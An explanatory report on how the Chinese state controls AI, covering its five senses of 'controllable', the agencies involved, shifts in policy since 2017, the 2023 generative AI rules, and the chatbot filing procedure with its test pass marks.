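# How the Chinese government controls advanced AI, and what control costs in the competition with US developers

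## What "controllable" means in Chinese AI policy, and who decides

The Chinese government both promotes and restricts artificial intelligence. Its "AI Plus" plan calls for the penetration rate of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks as well as answering questions) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Regulators have also introduced binding rules. Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line* (2026) lists rules on recommendation algorithms from 2022, synthetic voices and faces from early 2023, generative AI from August 2023, and the labelling of AI-made content from September 2025. Leaders have shifted the balance between promotion and restriction several times since 2017, but their vocabulary, in which 可控 ("controllable") is a key term, has changed less.

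The word "controllable" has too many meanings. When officials or outside observers talk about China controlling AI, they may mean what a model tells the public, where the chips and software come from, what researchers and founders may do, which models may leave the country, or whether the system obeys the people who run it. These are separate problems, and solving one may not help with another.

### The models and the firms that build them

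Most of the policy now concerns large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, then trained further to follow instructions. The network stores what it has learned in numbers called parameters, or weights. The largest Chinese models have more than two trillion of them. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Open weights are not quite open source. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that Chinese developers who publish weights still keep their training data and training code private.

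Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and analysts use it as a rough proxy for the model's capability. The largest Chinese training runs stood at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in October 2026, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI cited by ChinaTalk. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities without the full cost of developing them.

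Six developers come up often. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) began as start-ups, while Alibaba (Qwen), Tencent (Hunyuan) and ByteDance (Doubao) are internet groups with large businesses outside AI. They are mostly private firms. There are also state laboratories, but RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy by the US research organisation, credits private technology companies with most of the sector's growth. The sector also includes many smaller firms. The industry ministry put the number of AI companies at over 6,600 in December 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай* (2026), a Bulgarian news report.

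So the state steers these firms but does not run them. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu 2026) summarises the whole approach with an official slogan, "the government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show" (政府搭台, 企业唱戏). The government supports companies with power stations, data centres, research money, subsidised computing time, and procurement rules that guarantee domestic chipmakers some customers. This support can be clumsy. RAND, for example, judged the allocation of AI chips to companies inefficient. The state can also intervene more forcefully, and during the 2020–2022 crackdown on technology companies, state entities took board seats in some cases. But even a regulator who can keep a chatbot off the market does not design the model, and this separation between officials and engineers matters for every kind of control discussed below.

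### Five kinds of control

Regulation began with control over **output**. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a US think tank, analysed China's three early measures on algorithms and AI and found that information control was a central goal of all three. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, calls this "content security" (内容安全). According to *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the bureaucracy by the policy analyst Sheehan, officials did not want AI to disrupt their existing controls over online content. The 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" (正能量), which Carnegie, in a later paper, considered too vague to enforce. The CAC has more control over chatbots, because a provider must test a public service and register it with the regulator before launch, a procedure known as filing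 (备案).

The phrase for control over the **supply of technology** is 自主可控, "independent and controllable". Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, used it on 25 April 2025 at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership. According to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), an account by the state news agency Xinhua, he called for breakthroughs in high-end chips and foundational software and for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software. China Daily, a state newspaper in English, used the wording "independent, controllable". The editor's notes to DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the session from a Stanford University project, explain 自主 as freedom from problematic foreign dependence or interference. In this sense, control means control by China as a country, and the danger is that a foreign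 government can cut off deliveries. The standard doesn't cover how fast a chip is or what the software running on it tells its users.

Later in the same account, Xi also asks for laws, monitoring and emergency response to ensure the "safety, reliability, and controllability of AI" (安全、可靠、可控). Officials often shorten this to 安全可控, "safe and controllable". The ambiguity here is in 安全, which means both "safety" and "security". A system could fail the test by threatening the state, harming the public, disturbing the information order or failing to follow its operators' instructions. The formula also goes back to a 2018 Politburo session, before modern chatbots existed. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, note in the DigiChina collection that Xi did not name a particular technology or describe a concrete risk in 2025.

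The narrowest reading of that formula is control over the **behaviour of the system itself**. Losing such control is called 失控 ("loss of control"), meaning that an AI system acts outside human command and people cannot readily stop or correct it. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a 2025 catalogue of risks from bodies under the CAC, discusses the problem at length. Science and Technology Daily (2025), a state newspaper, summed up the framework's aim as a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable AI ecosystem". Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports no established definition of "loss of control" in the Chinese literature on AI. Writers generally treat it as the opposite of control, which leaves "control" itself to be defined. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety*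 (2025) warns foreign readers not to let shared worries about rogue systems obscure how central the Party's political goals remain to Chinese AI, or how far those goals constrain individual companies.

Officials have borrowed the language for controlling the **export of models** from the other kinds of control. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed adding AI to its catalogue of restricted technology exports. The proposal was still in draft in late November, but exporters must already register, as Akin's law firm memo *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains. In answers to journalists, reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry spoke of guarding against technology that gets out of control or spreads improperly (技术失控和不当扩散). It also promised to make AI 安全可控 and to keep it always under human control (始终处于人类控制之下).

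The ministry's example for that last promise is software that writes and mutates malicious code, which a non-state group might obtain and use against critical infrastructure or government systems. That software would be doing what its user wanted. "Human control" in this passage therefore seems to mean, at least in part, control by the right people, so official uses of the phrase aren't always evidence of concern about AI that disobeys.

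There does not seem to be an official slogan for controlling people. Outsiders know about this kind of control largely from press reports, and the Carnegie Endowment has collected several about DeepSeek. Some employees reportedly had to hand in their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. Provincial officials in Zhejiang also reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's leadership, and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. If the reported reason for taking the passports is correct, the government is treating researchers as a matter of secrecy and doesn't need to use the term 可控 ("controllable").

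These can differ widely. For example, suppose a Chinese company trains a model on chips from the US firm Nvidia, passes the CAC's content tests, launches a chatbot and publishes the weights.

- Its output is controllable, at least in the chatbot that the company runs inside China. Someone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model to answer differently.
- Its supply of technology is not, because the next and larger training run depends on chips that Washington can withhold.
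- Its export is beyond control from the day of release, since nobody can call back a file that thousands of people have copied.
- Passing a test about politically sensitive questions is no evidence that the model will stop when an operator tells it to.

Nothing about the model determines whether its engineers are free to take a job in California. The example is plausible. In June 2025 RAND put the number of models trained on Huawei hardware, the main domestic alternative, at fewer than ten, and in September 2026 Yu wrote that imported chips still dominated the upper end of Chinese computing. Conversely, a model that a company trained wholly on Huawei chips and kept secret would satisfy 自主可控 but could still fail its content tests.

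### Who holds which lever

No single ministry is in charge of all of this control. Sheehan gives the fullest recent account of who does what, but warns that turf wars inside the Chinese bureaucracy are hard to follow from outside and that parts of his account are informed speculation. The table matches the main bodies to the five kinds of control.

| Kind of control | Main lever | Others with a hand in it |
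|---|---|---|
| Output | CAC: binding rules, testing and filing | TC260 (test standards), industry ministry (co-signs rules), police ministry (law enforcement) |
| Supply of technology | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and industry ministry: computing infrastructure, industrial policy | Science ministry (research funding), provinces (subsidies) |
| People | No single body visible | Provincial governments, in reported cases |
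| Export of models | MOFCOM: export catalogue and licences | Science ministry (joint author of the catalogue) |
| Behaviour of the system | CAC, through TC260 and the cybersecurity centre CNCERT | State security ministry (cyber vulnerabilities), industry ministry (ethics reviews) |

According to Sheehan, the real political power lies with the Communist Party commissions above these bodies. The CAC is close to that power because it doubles as the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. For most of the past five years, the CAC used its position to police political content. In roughly the last two years, it has moved into psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the practical risks of agents.

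TC260 does much of the detailed work. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions comparable to Western AI safety institutes, describes it as formally a committee within the national standards body, but Sheehan counts it in practice among the CAC's subordinate organisations. TC260 wrote the technical requirements for complying with the generative AI rules. It also published Framework 2.0 with CNCERT, and a new working group on AI safety is now helping to turn that list of risks into standards. The same committee therefore has a large say in both what chatbots may tell users about politics and how developers should guard against a system escaping human control.

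The NDRC, the economic planning body, advocates for growth. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and Chinese leaders saw how far behind their own companies were, they apparently gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries. They never announced this, and Sheehan cannot say how the coordination works or how well. The one visible sign of it is that the NDRC signed the July 2023 generative AI rules second, behind the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the order of signatures is one measure of influence in the Chinese system. The NDRC also leads the implementation of AI Plus and has a large role in computing infrastructure. It can also block a sale. According to ChinaTalk, a security review led by the NDRC resulted in the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore.

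MOFCOM had a minor role in AI until it began applying its export catalogue to models. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which works with MOFCOM on the catalogue, led on the national AI plan of 2017 but now has little part in domestic regulation. Since a reorganisation in 2023, the science ministry has served as the office of a Party commission on science. It concentrates on strategy, funding for major projects and "chokepoint" technologies, for which China still depends on other countries.

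The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology works more directly with industry. Its research institute, CAICT, tests and certifies AI products, and the ministry sets infrastructure targets. Its guidelines call for fast city-level computing networks to reach more than 75% coverage by 2028, according to Global Times' *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines*. In December 2026 the ministry said it would push work on high-performance chips and basic algorithms, 24 Chasa reports.

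The role of the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, is less clear. Sheehan says it has a part in testing models for cyber vulnerabilities. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that in September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, called for the government to quickly create a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. His speech shows interest at the top of the security apparatus, but it does not create a new legal power.

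Provincial governments both promote AI companies and help control them. They compete for these companies with subsidies and research parks, and set their own targets. Liaoning, an industrial province in the northeast, wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Provincial commerce authorities also help MOFCOM license exports of dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses), according to MLex's *China's Mofcom seeks feedback on draft regulations on dual-use export licenses* (2025). According to the reports about DeepSeek, Zhejiang's officials, rather than a ministry in Beijing, controlled would-be investors' access to the company.

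## Why the balance between development and control has shifted since 2017

Chinese leaders promoted AI with few restrictions in 2017, cracked down on technology companies from 2020, relaxed after ChatGPT appeared, and have tightened several controls since early 2025. In a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan argue that leaders tighten control when they think Chinese technology is strong and the economy is sound, and loosen it when they think the country is behind. Control reduces investment and slows development, and a confident government is more willing to accept those losses. If they are right, an outsider could predict the next shift from how leaders rate Chinese AI and how well the economy is doing.

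The first of these depends on perception, because leaders act on where they believe Chinese developers stand, which may differ from the developers' benchmark results.

### Four periods

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in 2017, which aimed to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. Singer and Sheehan describe the period from then until early 2020 as one of heavy investment and minimal regulation. The science ministry set up advisory committees and funded research, while provinces and cities drew up their own AI strategies. The state already had a large system of government venture capital funds that it could direct to AI. Private investors also put money into Chinese AI start-ups, whose share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, when the US share was 38%. Officials thought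 of AI mainly as a set of separate applications, such as face and speech recognition, and believed that China still had to catch up.

Regulators policed content even then. In April 2018 Chinese app stores temporarily removed Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, for circulating inappropriate material, and the authorities made the company add human oversight to its algorithms. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang sees this as an early sign of the fear of losing control over public discourse that later drove the AI rules (*The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

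The crackdown started in finance. On 2 November 2020, regulators published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. The next day the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. They later fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, then opened a cybersecurity investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York. According to Zhang, the campaign reduced the market value of large Chinese technology companies by over $1 trillion between 2020 and 2022. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media also date from this period.

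Singer and Sheehan connect the crackdown to the Party's confidence. Chinese companies such as SenseTime and Megvii dominated the global facial recognition market, and many in the Party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in important areas of AI. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, so the damage from the crackdown looked bearable.

The timing fits less well, because the campaign began in 2020, when lockdowns had cut growth to 2.3% and the 2021 figure was not yet known. The first target was Ant, a lender, and confidence in facial recognition does not readily explain why the government would stop a lender from selling shares. In a 2024 interview with The Wire China, Zhang said that the central bank had been tightening its oversight of financial technology since 2018, after scandals at two private financial groups, and feared that Ant would be the next bubble. Singer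 and Sheehan also mention Xi's campaign against inequality and the Party's centenary in 2021. Technological confidence may have made the government more willing to act without being the reason for the crackdown.

The catch-up period, from late 2022 to early 2025, is the best evidence for the thesis. When ChatGPT came out, Chinese leaders saw that their developers had fallen behind. The US had restricted exports of advanced AI chips a month earlier. Stockpiles and new chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules later reduced the effect, but nobody knew that yet. Economic growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and people had protested in the streets against the Covid lockdowns. Both of Singer and Sheehan's conditions favoured loosening control, and officials loosened it.

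Chinese leaders regained confidence in the country's technology after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, with performance comparable to the best American models, but the economy remained weak. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Singer and Sheehan call this the first time since 2017 that technological confidence and economic growth had moved in opposite directions, and they do not claim to know which would have more influence on policy. They saw early signs of control in the labelling rules, a planned digital ID system for internet users, and the restrictions on DeepSeek's staff and investors.

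The government also pushed hard for growth. AI Plus, its initiative to spread AI through the economy, was at that stage more of a "policy meme" than a plan, because it did not divide tasks among the ministries. Local governments and state-owned companies still rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models, many of them despite heavy debts. The government issued a fuller plan in August 2025. Singer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* says the plan covers six sectors and also calls for assessments of the risk to employment.

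Singer and Sheehan's claim that the two factors, economic growth and leaders' view of Chinese AI, had never diverged before is open to question. By their own figures, the economy grew at a healthy rate of about 6.5% between 2017 and 2020, while leaders thought Chinese AI was behind and chose development over control. If that counts as a divergence, it suggests that leaders' view of the technology matters more than the growth rate, and Singer and Sheehan should have predicted tighter control after DeepSeek with less hesitation.

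### How officials softened the 2023 rules on generative AI

The CAC published a draft of its rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. The final text came out in July and took effect on 15 August. The comparison below uses DigiChina's translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), and AGORA's translation of the final text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

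| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public; research and internal use exempt |
| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | "Effective measures" to increase these qualities |
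| Security assessment before launch | Every service to the public | Services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Response to forbidden output | Filtering, and retraining within three months to prevent a repeat | Prompt removal and retraining, with no deadline; report to the authorities |
| Profiling of users | Forbidden | No ban |
| Overreliance and addiction | Protection for all users | Protection for minors |
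| Fines under the rules themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The changes to accuracy and training data mattered most to developers. Much of an LLM's training text comes from the internet, and no company can guarantee that all of it is true. Every model also sometimes produces false statements, so the draft would have put every provider in breach from the first day. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe the change as a move from duties about outcomes to duties about conduct, under which a provider has to show that it tried to make its training data and output accurate.

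The exemption for research and internal use was also large. A laboratory could train a model, and a bank could run one for its own staff, without falling under the rules. Dropping the fine mattered less, because the maximum was about $14,000, a trivial amount for a company like Baidu, and the final text still lets regulators suspend a service or apply the penalties in other laws.

Officials relaxed requirements that engineers could not meet or would have found very burdensome, but they conceded little on politics. Both versions require content in line with the "core socialist values" and forbid incitement to subversion or separatism. The final text drops a catch-all ban on content that may upset the economic or social order, but adds a ban on content that harms the nation's image. It also requires providers to report illegal content to the authorities, and allows the CAC to have foreign services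 blocked if they break the rules.

Several groups had asked for changes to the draft. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments. Baidu, which had released an invitation-only chatbot a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar changes. Sun and Zeng add Xiaomi, SenseTime, Megvii and others, along with research institutes affiliated with the industry ministry and other bodies, but say only that their comments "appear" to have influenced the result. In the title of her analysis of the final rules, the scholar Zhang Linghan expressed a common view, that failure to develop is the greatest threat to security.

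Other ministries had joined the process by then. The NDRC's signature suggests that growth had gained ground, because the CAC had issued its rules on algorithms and synthetic media without the NDRC. It had issued both with the industry and police ministries, and the algorithm rules with the market regulator as well. The usual evidence is the NDRC's second place among the signatories, and Singer and Sheehan add that such rankings affect budgets and careers. But the ranking is weaker evidence than the signature, because the State Council customarily lists the NDRC ahead of the education, science, industry and police ministries. The NDRC was also gaining a more general role at this time, through a procedure for checking how new regulations would affect the economy and business sentiment.

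The final text contains three articles that promote the industry, including a promise of "tolerant and cautious" regulation. According to Sun and Zeng, bodies other than the CAC are responsible for promoting AI. The timing also suited the wider economic message, as the newsletter Pekingnology reported that same week that China's second-ranking leader had given the big technology companies a boost.

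This episode supports the cycle thesis but also shows how much it leaves out. The CAC published its strict draft more than four months after ChatGPT's release. Although the economy was weak and leaders knew they were behind, the regulator still used its usual tools. It retreated only after companies, scholars and other ministries pushed back. The leaders' sense of weakness seems to have given these groups an opportunity, but the thesis does not predict how quickly anyone would use it.

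### The comprehensive AI law

These rules are still "interim", and China has no general AI law. The State Council listed a draft law among its priorities on 31 May 2023, according to *China*, a memo by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote a model text, and DigiChina published expert comments on it that August. The State Council's plan for 2024 also included the draft law, but its plan for 2025 did not. According to Zhang Linghan, quoted in the newsletter Geopolitechs, the 2025 plan mentioned only advancing legislation for AI's sound development.

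The law returned to the agenda in 2026, at least in the cabinet. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026) reports that in March the head of the legislature promised more research on AI legislation. In May the State Council went further and planned to accelerate "comprehensive" legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). Meanwhile, the courts have had to rely on older laws. *China issues first judicial rules for AI-related disputes*, by the Kazakh news agency Qazinform, describes an opinion that the Supreme People's Court published on 7 September. The 24-provision opinion tells judges to apply ordinary fault-based liability to harm from AI unless an existing law sets a stricter standard.

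On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, told a press conference that the government was speeding up the work. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, a Vietnamese news report, Wang promised safety standards covering models from development to operation, as well as transition periods for companies and regulatory sandboxes, in which they can test products under looser rules. He also said that developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The next day Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) that the country still had no unified AI law. When the legislature's standing committee closed its session on 6 November, it ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists new laws on corruption,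 public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities from the same session, but none on AI.

The history of the general AI law does not fit the cycle thesis well. Singer and Sheehan attribute the law's delay to the pro-development mood after ChatGPT. But the State Council kept the draft on its list in 2023 and 2024, when leaders felt China was behind, and removed it in 2025, a few months after DeepSeek had restored their confidence. The law's progress is also a poor gauge of how strict the leadership wants to be, because the NDRC wants the law to support data, computing power and algorithms as well as impose controls.

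### The thesis in 2026

Several controls became tighter during 2026, even as analysts reported that the best Chinese models were falling further behind the best American ones. Under a simple version of the thesis, the rules should have loosened. On 10 April the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI services that simulate human companions, the first national regulation of its kind according to a University of Cologne blog. The NDRC led the review that undid Meta's purchase of Manus, and officials required more researchers to get approval before travelling. In October MOFCOM drafted export restrictions on AI, and the following month Wang announced his life-cycle standards.

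Singer and Sheehan could reply that leaders did not feel behind, since Chinese open-weight models were popular abroad and politicians may care more about that than about a benchmark. This is possible, but outsiders cannot observe the leadership's confidence directly and infer it partly from policy. If they treat tighter policy as evidence of confidence, and then use confidence to explain the tighter policy, no event could prove the thesis wrong. Testing the thesis requires a measure of confidence that does not depend on the rules, such as internal assessments or speeches made before a change of course.

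Another possible defence is that officials respond to a change in mood only after a delay. The CAC was still writing strict rules months after ChatGPT's release, and officials in 2026 might also have been following an earlier mood. If so, loosening should follow within a year or so. Wang's transition periods and sandboxes could be the start of it, or just the usual concessions that come with a new law.

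A better explanation is that feeling behind can lead a government to loosen some controls and tighten others. Strict rules on training data slow domestic developers, so a government that feels behind has a reason to relax them. But a country with few top laboratories has more to lose from each departure, so the same feeling may make its government more determined to keep researchers at home and block the sale of promising companies. Much of the tightening in 2026 concerned people, companies and technology leaving China. The thesis assumes that all controls tighten or loosen together, and it was based largely on content rules and the treatment of internet platforms.

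The dial model also describes state support poorly. The government launched its programme to build data centres in the energy-rich western provinces in 2022, during the crackdown, and has continued it through every policy shift since. That fits Yu's picture of a stage built by the state better than a cycle of tightening and loosening.

### Other explanations

Outside shocks explain much of the timing. Zhang told The Wire China that the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data, alarmed Chinese regulators around 2018 and eventually led to the rules on recommendation algorithms. ChatGPT prompted the rules on generative AI, and DeepSeek-R1 changed the mood in 2025. But a shock doesn't determine how strict the response is, since ChatGPT came before both the severe draft of April 2023 and the mild text of July.

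Competition between ministries explains that difference better. According to Zhang, the CAC wanted strict content rules while the NDRC and the industry and science ministries wanted growth, and the growth side prevailed in the final text. In 2023 the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the CAC's leading role might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content. The events of 2026 partly support this, but they also make the division between the two camps less clear. The NDRC, which Zhang places on the growth side, announced the new safety standards and led the review of Manus. Ministries apparently want authority over AI and will take it by promoting or restricting the technology, depending on what the leadership wants.

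This is close to Zhang's broader theory, which is the main scholarly alternative to the cycle thesis. She argues that Chinese officials answer to their superiors rather than to voters or courts, so they watch for signals about what the leadership wants. Regulators do too little when the leadership favours an industry, because they fear getting in the way. When it turns against the industry, every agency tries to prove its loyalty and expand its powers, and together they regulate too much. New laws are also signals. On this view, the softened rules of 2023 protected the public very little and mainly signalled to investors and officials that the leadership favoured AI. Within three weeks of the rules taking effect, eleven companies reportedly had approval to launch.

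Zhang's theory explains why Chinese regulation swings so far, which Singer and Sheehan's does not. Theirs is about what makes the leadership change its signal, which hers explains less fully, so both can be true. In 2024 Zhang predicted that regulators were highly unlikely to act aggressively against any large AI company, because memories of the crackdown had made them cautious. The treatment of Manus does not refute this, because Manus is a start-up. But her theory implies that if the leadership did send a clear signal against AI companies, the response would be much harsher than anything in 2026.

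The last explanation is that officials have become more worried about the technology itself. Before ChatGPT, "AI safety" in Chinese policy mostly meant controlling content. Since then, scholars close to the government have begun to discuss catastrophic risks. Singer reports that experts convened by the standards committee TC260 have looked at job losses, emotional dependence on AI companions, and open-weight models that might help novices make biological weapons. AI Plus may add to these worries, because the faster companies and local governments adopt AI, the sooner it could displace graduates in a country where youth unemployment has already exceeded 20%. The push for development would then create demand for control, whether or not leaders feel confident.

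This explanation fits the 2026 rules on companions and the planned safety standards better than the cycle thesis, since neither depends on who is ahead. It is less convincing for travel approval or the Manus review, where officials had an obvious interest in keeping talent and technology at home. Stated concern is also weak evidence, because a ministry that wants more power has an incentive to describe its plans as safety measures. Stronger evidence would be a rule that slows a leading Chinese developer because of what its model might do, with no political content or foreign buyer involved.

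## Control over what language models say

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first let officials question the chatbot. This is the easiest control on Chinese AI to study from outside because it has written rules, numerical pass marks and a public list of approved services. It is also the reason for much of the political training that Chinese developers give their models, so any estimate of how much control hurts their ability to compete has to start with what officials ask for.

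### From application to launch

Article 17 of the Interim Measures, the 2023 rules that officials softened before publishing, requires providers to file any generative AI service that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. Officials apply this requirement to practically every chatbot and image generator open to the public, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, although the wording suggests many exceptions. Bit Wise, the pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor who wrote it, interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Providers have reportedly had to file some products meant only for business customers too, although Article 2 exempts organisations that do not offer their service to the public.

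Companies face two procedures with similar names. Algorithm filing dates from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. A company has ten working days after launch to enter its details in an online system, which the lawyers described as largely a formality. The harder procedure, which they call large-model filing, was introduced for generative AI and takes place before launch. According to the Carnegie Endowment, CAC officials learned from algorithm filing what information to ask AI companies for and which demands were technically feasible.

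A filing guide from the Guangzhou city government describes the large-model procedure as follows:

1. The company notifies the provincial office of the CAC and receives a form.
2. It gathers its documents, tests the model in-house and sets up test accounts for the officials.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model.
4. If the office is not satisfied, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model, then submits again.
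5. The provincial office sends a successful application to the central CAC, which carries out its own document and technical review.
6. The company receives a filing number, or has to start again if the central review goes against it.

The documents include a security assessment report, the service agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company must also describe its training data and content moderation. The test accounts come in two versions, one with the extra moderation layer and one without, so officials can see whether a safe answer comes from the model or from the moderation layer.

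Outsiders don't know exactly what the officials ask. Everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that content is the top priority, and some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced the tests to other agencies. Sources disagreed on whether provincial offices test models themselves or only forward the documents. According to the Guangzhou guide, they do test models, but practice may differ between provinces. One lawyer said a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again. But it can get stuck repeating this process for a long time.

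Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Zhang reported that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Sheehan thought regulators were treating registration like licensing, because they accepted a registration only once the model satisfied them. For companies that launch their own models, the evidence favours Sheehan, since the CAC gets access before launch and can keep the service offline.

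Companies that build on someone else's model face lighter requirements. If an application calls a filed model through an API (an interface that lets one program use another), its provider registers with the local CAC office and does not have to submit a security assessment report. A bank that builds a customer chatbot on Alibaba's filed model, for example, has less to do than Alibaba did. Officials can concentrate on the companies that train models, because the controls on those models carry over to most applications.

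The number of approved services has grown every year, as the table shows. The 2023 figures come from Cui (2025), *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, the 2024 figures from MLex (2025), *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024*, and the 2025 figures from MLex (2026), *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*. The 2026 figures are the totals in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) minus the 2025 totals.

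| Period | New filings | Total filings at end of period | New registrations of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 | Not published |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 |
| 2026, to 31 October | 497 | 1,245 | 520 |

The pace of new filings also increased during 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists 48 for January and February, and the CAC counted 133 for September and October.

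These are counts of services, and one company may file several. The CAC publishes only its approvals, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45% of 305 Chinese models had completed filing, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to launch a public service. At the time, one of Bit Wise's lawyers said that the CAC was struggling to keep up with applications. In August the head of the CAC promised a simpler process. The agency has since approved far more services each year, but the totals don't show whether it found more staff and better methods or looks at each service less closely.

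### The pass marks

Companies know much more about the tests they have to run themselves. In February 2024 the standards committee TC260 published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It set out how companies should assess their services before filing, and already included a keyword list, a bank of test questions and a test of refusals. In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology - Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

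The "T" in the standard's number means that it is recommended and not binding by itself. But the standard's introduction links it to filing and registration, so a company that ignores it puts its application at risk. The drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which have to pass the test themselves. This may be one reason why engineers can meet the requirements.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values" and closely follow Article 4 of the Interim Measures, including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. The other 14 include copyright, trade secrets, privacy, defamation and seriously inaccurate medical or financial information. None of the 31 risks involves a system that deceives people or copies itself, although the 2024 document told providers to be cautious about AI with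 such abilities.

The main numerical requirements are these:

| Test | Minimum sample | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample, size not fixed | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data for each type | At least 98% acceptable |
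| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

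The standard's main text sets the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass mark for answers. The sample sizes and the two refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference", so assessors have more freedom to depart from them.

The 90% test can separate models whose rates of acceptable answers differ by only a few percentage points. Suppose that a model gives acceptable answers to 88% of the questions in the bank. On 1,000 questions it will average 880 acceptable answers, and it needs 900. If each question is an independent draw, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 10 answers, so the model must score about two standard deviations above its average and will pass about 3% of the time. A model with a true rate of 92% will pass about 99% of the time, and one at exactly 90% about half the time. A lucky pass is even less likely in a full assessment, because the model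 must pass both the human check and the software check.

The refusal tests are less precise because they use only 300 questions. A model that refuses 6% of reasonable questions is over the limit, but by the same kind of calculation it would still pass more than a quarter of the time.

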